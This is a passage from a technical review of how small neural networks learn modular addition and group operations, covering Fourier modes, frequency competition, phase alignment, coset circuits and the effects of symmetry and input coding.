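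McCracken and colleagues also found two changes that make networks keep only a few frequencies instead of all of them. With one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, a network keeps about half as many frequencies as the modulus. Adding either a trainable embedding or more hidden layers cuts this to a number that grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The embedding result supports the idea that a shared embedding makes frequencies compete across the network, but this can't be the only cause, since adding layers has the same effect. They say they don't know why the change happens.

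Their abstract algorithm fits fully connected networks and transformers with one to four layers, and both prime and composite moduli. Because it covers networks that compute their answers in quite different ways, it predicts less about any particular one. They also limit their universality conjecture to group tasks.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) adds another architecture, the diffusion model, which is used in many image generators. The model learned to add numbers shown as pictures, and it also grokked and learned periodic features. In one setting, however, each number always had the same picture, so the pictures worked much like one-hot tokens. Throughout this research, the architecture varies more than the task. Every task has an exact rule and an exact symmetry, so the results can't show what happens without them.

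### Symmetry in the data

Word-embedding models represent the months in a circle, which counts against the view that circles are specific to modular arithmetic. Karkada and colleagues trace this circle to translation symmetry in text and suggest that the geometry of representations is "largely governed by task-agnostic and architecture-agnostic principles".

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the argument to other kinds of symmetry. They prove that if a group's operations leave the statistics of a family of words unchanged, the embeddings of those words consist of entries from the group's irreducible representations. They test this on months, musical chords and stars.

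These are the same building blocks that Chughtai and colleagues reported in networks trained on group tasks. A network that learns to add and a model that learns which words occur together have little in common apart from the symmetry of their data, so symmetry is a natural explanation for the shared building blocks. But Storan and colleagues point out that the group is the task in the toy networks, whereas in text it acts on concepts whose statistics happen to be symmetric. Applying their theory to the training of toy networks therefore extends it, although Wang and colleagues' derivation of the waves in toy networks from a shift symmetry supports this extension.

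In modular addition, no frequency has a built-in advantage, so the ones that survive depend on the random starting weights, whereas in Karkada and colleagues' theory the dominant frequencies depend on the data. Months that are close together in the year occur together more often, which makes the slowest wave the strongest, and plotting that wave's sine and cosine parts gives a circle. Retraining from new random weights should therefore change the surviving frequencies in a toy transformer but not the dominant ones in a word-embedding model.

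Symmetry can explain only part of what language models learn. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words will not have symmetric statistics. Karkada and colleagues derive their theory for word embeddings and note that large language models can also adapt a word's representation to its context, such as when "May" could be a month or a verb.

### What each view predicts

Changing one property of the task at a time would help decide between these views. For instance, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) adds label noise to addition modulo 97, training networks with 5% to 30% of the labels wrong.

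None of the authors above addresses all six properties, so most of the table below is inferred from their views. Sentences that name authors give those authors' own predictions or results. The symmetry column covers only which waves end up strong, because the theory describes finished embeddings and does not explain phase alignment between layers or late clean-up.

| Property relaxed | Details belong to the task | General training mechanisms | Symmetry in the data |
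|---|---|---|---|
| Small, enumerable input space | Competition and alignment continue only if the task is still modular addition. Nanda and Lieberum find no delay when data is plentiful, which leaves little for late clean-up to do. | He and colleagues find competition and alignment for other values of p if the network is wide enough. Clean-up shrinks when there are few memorised answers to remove. | Waves remain, because they depend on average statistics and not on seeing every input. |
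| One-hot tokens | Competition and alignment disappear if the new encoding allows an easier solution. Clean-up still removes memorised answers. | McCracken and colleagues find fewer frequencies with a trainable embedding. Competition therefore extends across neurons, while alignment and clean-up continue. | The waves that match the similarities between inputs end up strongest. |
| Exact symmetry | Frequencies stop competing and phases stop aligning, because waves no longer solve the task. Clean-up may continue. | Competition and alignment continue between patterns that now affect one another. Clean-up spares whatever helps with the irregularities. | Karkada and colleagues expect slow waves to remain when words are unevenly spaced. |
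| A single skill, with capacity to spare | Neurons serve several skills, so single frequencies and aligned phases are hard to find. Clean-up has few idle neurons to remove. | McCracken and colleagues find more secondary frequencies in narrower networks. Competition is therefore less complete, alignment continues within each pattern, and clean-up frees weights for other skills. | Storan and colleagues predict that embeddings with too few dimensions lose the weakest waves. |
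| Uniform sampling, no long tail | Competition and alignment become less regular. Rare answers stay memorised, so clean-up is incomplete. | He and colleagues find that networks memorise common examples first. Competition and alignment should also favour common patterns, with clean-up coming last for rare ones. | Karkada and colleagues adjust for how common each word is. Uneven word frequencies alone should therefore leave the waves intact. |
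| Deterministic labels | Competition and alignment continue while the underlying rule is modular addition. Clean-up is as fragile as grokking and may disappear. | Competition and alignment continue, because random errors favour no frequency. Clean-up is partial, because memorising the errors still lowers the training loss. | Waves remain, because random errors largely cancel in the averages. |

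## Exact symmetry and the separation of Fourier modes

He and colleagues relied on the exact symmetry of modular addition to derive the growth equations for p = 23, but they wrote the weights as waves from the start, which assumes that waves are the right way to split up the weights. Wang and colleagues instead derive the waves from the training table.

### From the training table to waves

Suppose each neuron has three lists of p weights: u for the first input, v for the second and w for the possible answers. For each x, Wang and colleagues look at how often every combination of y and answer occurs in the training data. With p = 5 and all 25 pairs, x = 1 occurs once with each y, and the answer is always y + 1. These counts form a grid, S₁, with a row for each y and a column for each answer from 0 to 4. The grids for x = 2 and x = 3 have the same pattern, moved further along:

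| y | Row of S₁ | Row of S₂ | Row of S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

As a matrix, S₁ shifts a list by one place, so it turns the five weights from the earlier example, (1, 2, 0, −1, −2), into (2, 0, −1, −2, 1). Shifting by one place and then by two is the same as shifting by two and then by one, so S₁S₂ = S₂S₁ = S₃. Because the shift matrices commute, they share a full set of eigenvectors, which are lists that each matrix only multiplies by a number.

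To find these lists, suppose S₁ multiplies every entry of a list by ω. Five shifts restore the original list, so ω⁵ = 1. One solution is ω = 1, which gives a constant list. The other four are complex numbers that represent turns of 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, and their lists are the Fourier modes. The lists for 72° and 288° combine into real waves of frequency 1, and the lists for 144° and 216° combine into real waves of frequency 2.

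Shifting a real wave changes only its phase. In the example, the magnitudes of the two waves stay at 1.90 and 0.62. The first wave's phase increases by 72°, from −67.6° to 4.4°, and the second's by 144°, from −63.7° to 80.3°.

The shift matrices affect training because they appear in the gradient. While the weights are small, the gradient is a sum of terms of decreasing size. The first of these terms vanish because x alone gives no information about the answer. The largest remaining term gives

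rate of change of u(x) = c × [average over y of v(y)·w(x + y) − (average of v)·(average of w)] − λ·u(x)

where c is a constant and λ is the strength of the weight decay.

The first average is taken over the five values of y, and it multiplies v by a copy of w shifted by x places. If v and w are both waves of frequency 1, with magnitudes B and G and phases φ₂ and ψ, the average is ½BG·cos(72°·x + ψ − φ₂), which is also a wave of frequency 1. If v has frequency 1 and w has frequency 2, the products sum to zero, so the average is zero for every x. A frequency in u can therefore grow only through the same frequency in v and w.

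The same reasoning applies to v and w. Let A and φ₁ be the magnitude and phase of the wave in u, and let D = φ₁ + φ₂ − ψ be the misalignment. Each frequency then follows its own set of equations:

rate of change of A = C·BG·cos D − λA

rate of change of B = C·AG·cos D − λB

rate of change of G = C·AB·cos D − λG

rate of change of D = −C·(BG/A + AG/B + AB/G)·sin D

These are the same growth equations as for p = 23, apart from the weight decay and the separate weights for the two inputs, so the phases align for the same reason.

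Wang and colleagues tested the equations on a small network with p = 7 and 50 neurons. They trained it alongside a simplified version that followed only the leading terms, starting both from the same weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and in 93% of those it matched the simplified version's prediction. Guessing would have been right about a third of the time, because there are three possible frequencies when p = 7.

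The separation is exact only when the table is complete and correct. If the pair (1, 0) is missing, the average for x = 1 lacks the product v(0)·w(1), and waves of different frequencies no longer cancel. When many pairs are missing at random, the gaps disturb the gradient, but not in any consistent direction. In a network trained on 80% of the pairs, some of them mislabelled, the predicted and actual gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 or more (an angle of at most about 26°). Approximate symmetry, such as that of the months in text, should give an approximate separation.

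### What the activation function contributes

The constant c in the gradient is proportional to the activation function's curvature at zero, so c is zero for a linear activation and for tanh, an S-shaped function with no curvature at its midpoint. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, networks with a linear activation barely learned the training pairs, and those with tanh generalised poorly. Networks with squaring or ReLU generalised well under suitable weight decay. The derivation doesn't strictly cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero, but ReLU neurons developed the same patterns.

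All these networks were trained on the same symmetric task, so symmetry alone doesn't produce the waves. The network also needs a way to multiply information about x by information about y.

As in the earlier equations, a frequency's small lead over the others becomes a huge one. Without weight decay, an aligned frequency's weights become infinite after a finite time under the approximation, and Wang and colleagues prove that the first frequency to reach this point becomes dominant. Real weights stay finite because the approximation fails once they are large, and the paper doesn't claim that it holds throughout training.

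With weight decay, an aligned frequency with equal magnitudes in all three lists (A = B = G) grows only if its magnitude starts above λ/C, and shrinks if it starts below. This fits the results from a network with p = 113 and 2,000 neurons, where most neurons shrank towards zero and the few that grew had a clear dominant frequency.

### Tables with a different symmetry

If the waves come from the table, a different table should produce different patterns. Wang and colleagues tried XOR on the numbers 0 to 63. XOR compares two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ, so 5 XOR 3 is 101 XOR 011, or 110, which is 6. Each x again gives a matrix that rearranges a list, and these matrices commute. Their shared eigenvectors are Hadamard patterns, which contain only one positive and one negative value. For example, one pattern changes sign between even and odd numbers, and another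 is positive for 0 to 31 and negative for 32 to 63.

The theory therefore predicts that each neuron will settle on one Hadamard pattern, the same in u, v and w. Neurons like this appeared and grew during training. Phase alignment is also simpler, because the coefficient of a Hadamard pattern has a sign but no angle. It only requires the output sign to equal the product of the two input signs.

This is good evidence that the table determines the patterns. XOR and modular addition both have one-hot inputs, few possible pairs, a single skill and an exact rule, but the weights form Hadamard patterns for XOR and cosine waves for modular addition.

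A symmetric table doesn't always lead to a simple solution. Wang and colleagues also built a table for p = 113 in which the answer is x + m(y − x), where m is 5 if y − x is a non-zero square modulo 113 and 3 if it is not. As in addition, every answer appears once in each row and column. Raising both inputs by 1 raises the answer by 1, but raising only one input has no regular effect, so the grids are not shift matrices and the Fourier modes are not their eigenvectors. Wang and colleagues state that their two-layer network generally cannot fit this table accurately. They used it only as a source of wrong labels, so they didn't study which patterns it would produce in the weights.

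Even the rule that a neuron has the same frequency in all three lists depends on the table. *Learning Words in Groups* (Shutman, Louidor and Tessler, 2025) studies operations that use an input more than once, such as a·a·b or a·b·a. In modular arithmetic, a·a·b becomes 2x + y. The gradient for u then compares v with a copy of w shifted by 2x places, so u receives a wave with twice the frequency of the other two. The task is still exactly symmetric, but its neurons would not count as single-frequency neurons in the usual sense.

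Shutman and colleagues found that ordinary two-layer networks could learn these operations too. On a group of 32 elements, for instance, networks with 64 neurons trained on 70% of the pairs computed a·b·a with a median test accuracy of 100%.

### When the order of the inputs matters

Modular addition and XOR give the same answer when their inputs are swapped, but the result of combining rearrangements of objects can depend on their order. For example, swapping the first two of three objects and then the last two gives a different result from making those swaps in the opposite order. The matrices for such a group don't all commute, so they can't share a full set of eigenvectors. They can only be split into common blocks, one for each irreducible representation. These groups can therefore have a small matrix for each representation, whereas modular addition has one complex number for each frequency.

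Chughtai and colleagues worked out how a network could use these matrices to combine two group elements, a and b. The network looks up a matrix for each input and multiplies the two to get the matrix for ab. To score a possible answer c, it multiplies that matrix by the matrix for the inverse of c and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum is largest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so multiplying them adds their angles. The score for answer j is 2cos(ω(x + y − j)), which is the useful cosine from the squaring calculation.

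They tested this account on the 120 rearrangements of five objects. The sign representation, which records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices, together explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. Calculating the loss from these two alone lowered it by 70%. The input weights used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 matrices.

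That describes a finished network, while the follow-up by He and colleagues covers training. Its proof that every neuron converges to a single frequency extends to any finite group, where each neuron ends up with a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, which real weights require). In each of the neuron's lists of weights, the matrix for that representation also becomes rank one, meaning it is a single column times a single row. In modular addition, this matrix is a single number, so the compression can't appear there.

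The reason only one frequency survives is easiest to see in modular addition. He et al. show that training increases an energy proportional to the sum of A·B·G·cos D over all frequencies. Each list of weights has a fixed length, so one frequency can grow only if others shrink. If the energy is 1 when a single perfectly aligned frequency takes up the whole length, it is only 0.71 when two frequencies share it equally and 0.30 when eleven do. Mixtures can be stationary points of training, but they are unstable, and the proof shows that a random start has zero probability of ending at a mixture.

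He and colleagues show that real training stays close to their small-score approximation for any fixed length of time if the scores start small enough, but their theorem describes what happens after infinitely long training. Their experiment on a group of 21 elements is therefore useful support. In it, each of the 20 strongest neurons kept one representation, and its matrices approached rank one.

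Another of their results suggests that modular addition is unusual in not favoring any frequency. On the 24 rearrangements of four objects, neurons learned larger representations more often than smaller ones, even though a smaller one can reach a higher energy. Larger representations have more entries, so a random start gives them more weight, and training amplifies that lead. In modular addition, all frequencies are the same size, so none has this advantage.

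### Representations or cosets

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studies how networks combine rearrangements of five and six objects. It reaches a different conclusion and describes a coset circuit. One coset consists of the 24 rearrangements of five objects that move object 1 to place 3. A network can combine facts like this without multiplying matrices. If the first rearrangement moves object 1 to place 3 and the second moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, then the two together move object 1 to place 5.

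Much of the evidence that networks use representations fits cosets equally well. For example, the permutations that move object 1 to place 3 form a coset. If we mark each permutation as 1 if it belongs to this coset and 0 if it doesn't, then subtract the average, the resulting list lies entirely within the standard representation. The even permutations also form a coset, which corresponds to the sign representation. A network that used only cosets of these two kinds would therefore need the same 17 dimensions that Chughtai and colleagues found.

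Choosing between the two accounts requires tests of the computation itself. Stander and colleagues checked their understanding of the coset circuit with causal experiments, including removing parts of the network and swapping internal activity between inputs. The abstract algorithm of McCracken and colleagues covers both accounts, so it can't be used to choose between them.

He and colleagues' theorem also leaves open whether trained networks favour cosets. A rank-one matrix corresponds to two directions, and a coset like the one above is the special case where the first direction picks out an object and the second a place. The energy doesn't favour this case over any other pair of directions. If trained networks do favour cosets, the cause must be something the theorem doesn't include, such as a different activation function.

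Addition modulo a prime is poorly suited to studying this difference. Its only cosets are single numbers and the whole set, so an exact coset circuit would have no cosets of intermediate size to use. The symmetry argument does not help either, because it is about which building blocks the weights contain, and two quite different computations can share them.

### Tasks without a group

A group has several properties at once, including associativity, (xy)z = x(yz), and an identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2026) varied these properties separately in *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra*. Their main example is multiplying complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers modulo 7 and i² = −1, which equals 6 modulo 7. There are 49 such numbers and 2,401 pairs to multiply.

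They first altered one multiplication rule at a time, for example by setting i² = 1. A single alteration could greatly lengthen or shorten the delay in grokking. But altering one rule can change most of the table. Setting i² = 1 changes 1,764 of the 2,401 answers.

It also replaces one symmetry with another. Under the original rule, the 48 non-zero elements form a group with the same structure as addition modulo 48. Under the new rule, 36 elements have inverses and form a group with the same structure as addition of pairs of numbers modulo 6. The experiment shows that the delay depends heavily on which exact structure a network has to learn, but it can't show what happens when a structure has a few flaws.

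In a broader test, Notsawo and colleagues considered all 5,764,801 multiplication rules of this size. About 98% of them are neither associative nor commutative and have no identity element. The researchers sampled ten rules of each available type and trained networks on 20% to 90% of the pairs. Associative rules without an identity element were the easiest to learn, especially if they were also commutative. The other types, including rules with all three properties and rules with none, were about equally easy to learn.

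Networks can therefore grok tasks that have no group structure. Notsawo and colleagues explain the easy cases by the fact that an identity element restricts which matrices can represent the rule, so removing it leaves more solutions. Some of these cases may also be easy because the rules are simple. They count 96 rules that are associative but not commutative, which is exactly the number of rules in which one input only multiplies the other by a number from 0 to 6. In those tasks, the network has to identify only which of the seven numbers that input stands for.

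A count by hand also disagrees with the paper on how many of the rules that are both associative and commutative have an identity element. The hand count gives 2,352 with one and 385 without, whereas the paper reports 996 and 1,741. The totals agree, so the paper may have put many rules with an identity element in the wrong group.

Even the least structured of these rules is very regular. Eight numbers determine all 2,401 answers, and doubling either input always doubles the answer. The experiments measured the delay and whether the network's features combined as the algebra requires, but not whether individual neurons specialised. They leave open whether modes still compete without the group structure.

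### A neuron that never chooses

Even when the table is perfectly symmetric, a neuron can fail to settle on a frequency, as the frozen ReLU neuron in Memana's counterexample does. For example, with p = 5, suppose the neuron is active only on the pair (0, 0), where its activation is 1. Its output weight for the correct answer, 0, is −1, and its other output weights are 0.

As training lowers the activation s and narrows the gap g between the output weights, g² − 0.625s² stays constant at 0.375. When the activation reaches zero, the weights freeze with a gap of √0.375, or about 0.61.

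Each list of input weights is then 0 for symbol 0 and a negative number, −b, for the other four. Subtracting the average leaves b × (0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2), a spike at one symbol. The squares of these values add up to 0.8b², and each of the two frequencies accounts for half of that. The output weights have the same shape with the opposite sign.

A spike contains every frequency equally, so each one has a share of 2/(p − 1). For p = 23 the squares add up to 22/23 (with b = 1) and each frequency accounts for 2/23, so its share is 1/11, or 9.1%. For p = 3 there is only one frequency and its share is 100%, so the smallest prime for which a neuron can fail in this way is 5.

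Memana proves that this happens with positive probability from a random start, while He and colleagues prove that a single winner emerges with probability one. The two results are compatible because they describe different kinds of training:

| | He and colleagues | Memana |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every pair, correctly labelled | Every pair, correctly labelled |
| Activation | Squaring | ReLU |
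| Length of the weight lists | Fixed | Free to change |
| Loss | Approximation for small scores | Exact cross-entropy |
| Outcome | One representation per neuron, with probability one | Equal shares for some starting weights, and no single frequency for others close to them |

Whether the Fourier modes separate depends mainly on the activation function. Waves of different frequencies cancel in the gradient only when it averages over every y. A squaring neuron responds to nearly every pair, so it gets the full average. A ReLU neuron that is active for only one pair gets a single term of that average, which has no shift symmetry, and the other p² − 1 pairs contribute nothing to its gradient. Fixing the length of each neuron's weight vector also helps, because it keeps the weights from shrinking toward zero.

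In stronger versions of the result, which Memana developed with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, the same failure occurs with smooth activations that are exactly zero for all negative inputs, so the corner in ReLU is not the cause. The failure also occurs in ordinary gradient descent, where the neuron can shut down after one step. Whether it occurs with activations that are positive everywhere, such as softplus, a smoothed ReLU, remains an open question.

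Exact symmetry therefore supplies the Fourier modes and keeps their equations separate, as long as a neuron responds to the whole table. But a neuron develops a single dominant frequency only if the growth law also magnifies one frequency's small lead over the others and the neuron stays active long enough for that lead to build up. In Wang and colleagues' test with p = 7, which used every pair and a smooth activation, about half of the neurons never developed a dominant frequency.

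## One-hot inputs and the tie between frequencies

In modular addition, one-hot tokens contain every frequency in equal strength, so the random starting weights determine which frequency has an early lead. The growth law then magnifies that lead.

### Why no frequency starts ahead

With p = 5, the one-hot vector for the number 0 is the list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. As a sum of waves, it is

0.2 + 0.4 cos(72°·j) + 0.4 cos(144°·j)

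The three terms add up to 1 at j = 0 and cancel at the other four positions. The vector for the number 1 is the same vector shifted by one place, which changes the phases of the waves but not their heights. For any odd p, every one-hot vector contains each frequency at a height of 2/p. The answers are also one-hot coded, so no frequency is stronger than another in them either.

When p is prime, the frequencies stay tied throughout training. For p = 5, doubling each number modulo 5 renames 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 0, 2, 4, 1 and 3. Correct sums stay correct (3 + 4 = 2 becomes 1 + 3 = 4), but a wave that completes one cycle over the new names completes two over the old ones. One-hot vectors don't encode the names, so renaming only reorders each neuron's weights, and random starting weights are equally likely in any order. Frequencies 1 and 2 therefore have exactly the same chance of being learned.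 For a larger prime, multiplying by other numbers turns any frequency into any other, so they all have the same chance.

Chance therefore decides which frequency wins the competition. Each neuron has its own random draw in the network of He and colleagues, while the network of Ding and colleagues has something closer to a single draw because all its neurons share an embedding.

### A code that favours some frequencies

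One way to break the tie is to use an input code whose frequencies differ in strength. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) starts from a template, which can be any list of p numbers, and encodes the number a as the template shifted by a places. The template 1, 0, 0, … gives ordinary one-hot tokens. The network receives the shifted templates for x and y and is trained to output the template shifted by x + y places, using squared error instead of cross-entropy.

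For an experiment with p = 20, they built the template from three cosine waves with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. A strength of 10 means a wave of height 1. Unlike one-hot tokens, these codes are closer together for some pairs of numbers than for others. The codes for 0 and 10 are 3.5 times as far apart as the codes for 0 and 1.

The network had 18 neurons with a squaring activation. It learned frequency 1 first, then 3, then 5. By the end, the neurons had separated into groups by frequency, with different phases within each group. In the theory, phase alignment also still holds, except that a neuron's two input phases add up to its output phase plus the template's phase at that frequency. A one-hot template has a phase of zero, which gives the usual rule that the input phases add up to the output phase.

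The order of learning follows from the growth equations. The template codes both inputs and the answer, so a frequency's strength enters three times, and its growth rate is proportional to the cube of its strength:

| Frequency | Strength in the template | Relative growth rate | Loss once the network has learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 64 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |

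The loss starts at 6.56, so learning frequency 1 removes about three-quarters of it. If only the inputs used the template and the answers stayed one-hot, strength would enter the growth rates twice, making them 16, 4 and 1. The experiment therefore exaggerates the effect of an uneven input code alone.

### How dormant neurons become active

Kunin and colleagues explain this step-by-step learning with an approximation they call alternating gradient flows. It applies to two-layer networks with very small starting weights and alternates between two steps.

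In the first step, some neurons are dormant, meaning they are too small to affect the output noticeably, so they don't affect one another either. Each has a utility, which measures how well its output matches the network's current error. Training turns the neuron's weights towards higher utility and makes them larger. While the neuron is small, its weights turn much faster than they grow. It then grows faster as it gets larger, until it becomes active.

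In the second step, the active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. The remaining error sets a new utility for the neurons that are still dormant, and the first step begins again. The loss plateaus during the first step and drops suddenly during the second.

In the p = 20 example, the error at first contains all three waves, and frequency 1 has the highest utility. Six neurons are enough to reproduce its wave exactly, because their phases can make the unwanted terms cancel. The error then contains only frequencies 3 and 5, so frequency 1 no longer has any utility for the remaining dormant neurons, and frequency 3 is learned next. Learning all three waves this way takes 18 neurons, the number used in the experiment. The minimum wait before a wave appears is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes the minimum wait eight times as long.

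For modular addition, the evidence for this account is that simulations of it closely match real training. Kunin and colleagues prove that it becomes exact as the starting weights approach zero, but their proof covers only a simpler type of network. They also acknowledge that loss curves often show no visible steps in practice, so the account may apply only under particular conditions.

Their claim that the utility has no local maximum except at the strongest frequency is too strong. If it were true, almost every random start would lead a neuron to that frequency. Utility multiplies three lists of weights together. Suppose a neuron of length 1 contains only frequency 3, and a small part ε of it moves to frequency 1. The neuron loses utility in proportion to ε² and gains it only in proportion to ε³. With ε = 0.1, the utility falls from 8 to about 7.94, in the units of the table's growth rates.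 Frequency 3 is therefore also a local maximum, and a neuron that starts close enough to it will stay there.

If the waves are already aligned, a start is "close enough" when frequency 3 is more than eight times as large as frequency 1. A random start should rarely give frequency 3 such a lead, so the template still determines the outcome in most cases. With one-hot tokens, all the maxima are equally high, so any lead is enough.

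### Other groups and longer sequences

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extend the theory to any finite group and to sequences of k elements, which the network has to combine in order. The template now has one number for each group element, and each irreducible representation has its own strength in the template. At each round, the neurons' highest possible utility belongs to whichever unlearned representation has the largest value of

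s^(k+1) / (C·n)^((k−1)/2)

Here s is the representation's strength and n is the size of its matrices (2 for 2 × 2 matrices). C is 1 for a real representation and 2 for a complex one. For two numbers and odd p, n is 1 and C is 2 throughout, so the ranking depends only on s³, as before.

In the paper's experiments, two-layer networks trained on templates with well-separated strengths learned the representations one at a time in the predicted order, for both commutative and noncommutative groups. When the strengths were similar, networks tended to learn several representations together, and they sometimes failed to learn very weak ones.

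The theory assumes that no two representations tie, but one-hot tokens give every representation a strength of 1. For addition modulo an odd number, the standard toy task, all the frequencies therefore tie, so the theory can't predict their order. With an even modulus, the one exception is the wave that alternates between 1 and −1. This wave is real, so its value for two inputs is 1, compared with 0.71 for the other frequencies.

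In groups where order matters, one-hot tokens still favour small representations. The six symmetries of a triangle, for example, have one non-constant representation with n = 1 and another with n = 2. Their values are 1 and 0.71 when there are two elements to combine, and 1 and 0.25 when there are five. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on this group with one-hot tokens and found that the delay between learning the first representation and the second grew with sequence length. They also changed the size of the starting weights for each length, so length may not be the only cause.

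They present this fixed order, from small representations to large ones, as a form of the strong universality that Chughtai and colleagues' evidence seemed to contradict. They say the effect is too slight to see easily with two elements. The follow-up by He and colleagues suggests that the head start larger representations get from random weights can even outweigh this effect. The formula ranks representations by the highest utility they can reach, but a random neuron may climb to a nearer, lower maximum.

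Two-layer networks need more neurons to handle longer sequences. In the solution that Marchetti and colleagues construct for modular addition, the number of neurons per frequency rises from 6 for two numbers to 96 for five. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time, can avoid this increase by combining each new element with the result so far. The recurrent networks they trained also learned representations one at a time, and the weights that carry information from one step to the next mostly connected neurons with the same representation. Specialisation therefore also occurs in recurrent networks, although the theory of how it develops doesn't yet cover them.

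### Data that breaks the tie

The order of the training data can break the tie without changing the input code. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) describes networks trained on modular arithmetic with p = 9,973 and the examples in a fixed order. One ordering used steps of 99, and the network's embedding developed a harmonic series starting at frequency 101. A wave with 101 cycles over 9,973 numbers repeats every 98.7 numbers, so it almost matches the steps. By the end of training, the 14 strongest frequencies were all multiples of 101.

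A second network was trained on the examples in a random order, kept the same throughout training. Its strongest frequency became 2,205, which was also the strongest in that ordering. In both cases, the order depends on the numbers' names, so the renaming argument no longer applies.

One-hot tokens do not distinguish toy networks from language models. A language model's lookup of a token's vector is the same as multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix, and before that step "May" is no closer to "June" than to "carburettor".

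The difference comes from the data. Tokens in text aren't interchangeable, so renaming them at random would change the task, and some frequencies may be more likely to be learned than others. *Convergent Evolution* reports that models as different as transformers and classical word embeddings represent numbers with the same dominant periods of 2, 5 and 10. If each model's periods were selected independently at random, the models would be very unlikely to all share the same ones.

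### Symbols without fixed meanings

A word's meaning also depends on context, while the symbol for 70 in modular addition always means 70. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, studied an extreme case in which symbols have no fixed meaning. For each training sequence, they picked one or more groups, such as addition modulo 5 or the symmetries of a square, and assigned the elements at random to a set of 16 symbols. A symbol could stand for the number 3 in one sequence and for a reflection in the next. Each sequence listed 200 facts, each giving two symbols and the result of combining them. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict each next token.

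The tokens are still one-hot, and each group is still exactly symmetric. But a fixed wave over the symbols is now useless, because the symbols have no lasting order. If the shift grids from the previous section were averaged over all possible assignments, no regular shift would remain. Todd and colleagues report that the network relied on relations between the facts in the sequence, and not on Fourier features. They identified three mechanisms besides exact copying:

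- **Commutative copying.** An attention head, which is a component that looks up information elsewhere in the sequence, finds the same question with its symbols swapped and copies the answer. The same head does the exact copying. It copies even when swapping is wrong, so on swapped questions about the symmetries of polygons, the symbol it favoured was right only 32.5% of the time.
- **Identity recognition.** The network detects from earlier facts that one of the two symbols leaves others unchanged. It raises the scores of both symbols in the question and lowers the score of the identity, which leaves the right answer on top.
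- **Cancellation.** The network collects the symbols that belong to the same group and rules out those that can't be the answer. Suppose a group has the elements k, r and t, and the sequence contains rr = t and rk = r. Combining r with different elements must give different results, so rt can't be t or r and must be k.

Todd and colleagues tested these mechanisms by intervening on the network's internal activity. In one test, they took 5,000 questions that didn't involve the identity and pushed the activity in the direction typical of identity questions. The network then answered 99.2% of them with one of the two symbols in the question, which is never right when the question doesn't involve the identity.

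The network was worse at chaining facts together through associativity. On sequences of 100 facts designed to test this, it got 56.5% right, compared with 100% for identity and 92% for cancellation.

They also tested the network on structures with eight elements that were absent from its training. The accuracies below are for questions that it could not answer by either kind of copying:

| Structure | Rules that it must obey | Accuracy |
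|---|---|---|
| New groups | Associativity, an identity and inverses | Nearly perfect |
| Semigroups | Associativity | Nearly perfect with enough facts |
| Quasigroups | Each answer appears once in every row and column of the table | At most 50% |
| Magmas | None | Close to zero |

The low score for magmas was unavoidable, because no rule connects a missing answer to the others. Accuracy reached 100% with about 50 facts on quasigroup questions where cancellation left only one possible answer, so this mechanism also works outside groups. The result for semigroups is harder to explain, since associativity is the rule the network applied least reliably.

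The network learned skills in the same order across random starts. It first learned the format of the facts, then how to tell which symbols belong together, then copying, then identity and cancellation, and finally some use of associativity.

The experiment removes fixed meanings, but it also changes the task in other ways. For example, exact copying alone could solve about 68% of the training questions, which leaves much less training pressure to learn arithmetic. Ordinary words also keep most of their meaning from one passage to the next, so language lies somewhere between this task and modular addition. Still, the result shows that one-hot tokens and an exact group structure are not enough to produce frequency competition, because the symbols also need stable meanings for the same wave to be useful in every example.

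### Which part depends on one-hot coding

One-hot coding makes it random which frequency wins, but only when all symbols also play the same role in the data. An uneven template or a fixed order of examples removes most of this randomness.

Neurons can specialise in a single frequency without one-hot coding. Those in the p = 20 experiment did so even though their inputs were sums of waves. This happened because utility multiplies the weights of both layers, so a single frequency is better than a slight mixture, whatever the strengths in the template. A network trained on data with uneven statistics could therefore still have specialised neurons, but the data would largely determine what they specialised in. The evidence for this comes from tasks with an exact symmetry and from training on all possible inputs, or on a constant supply of fresh ones.

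## Full coverage, uniform sampling and the missing long tail

In the derivation by Wang and colleagues, waves of different frequencies cancel because the gradient averages over every input pair with equal weight. Such an average isn't possible for text, but modular addition data can also omit some pairs and sample others unevenly while the rule stays the same.

### Training on every pair, or on some of them

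In the p = 23 experiments of He and colleagues, networks trained on all 529 pairs developed single-frequency neurons and aligned phases. Networks trained on 75% of the pairs developed them too, but with more noise. Full coverage therefore isn't necessary for either feature and mostly just reduces the noise.

The clean-up of memorised answers depends on coverage. If the training set is the whole addition table, memorising every answer and applying the rule of addition give identical outputs, so accuracy tests cannot distinguish them. Weight decay can still shrink outcompeted frequencies and idle neurons, but a late jump in held-out accuracy can occur only if some pairs are excluded from training.

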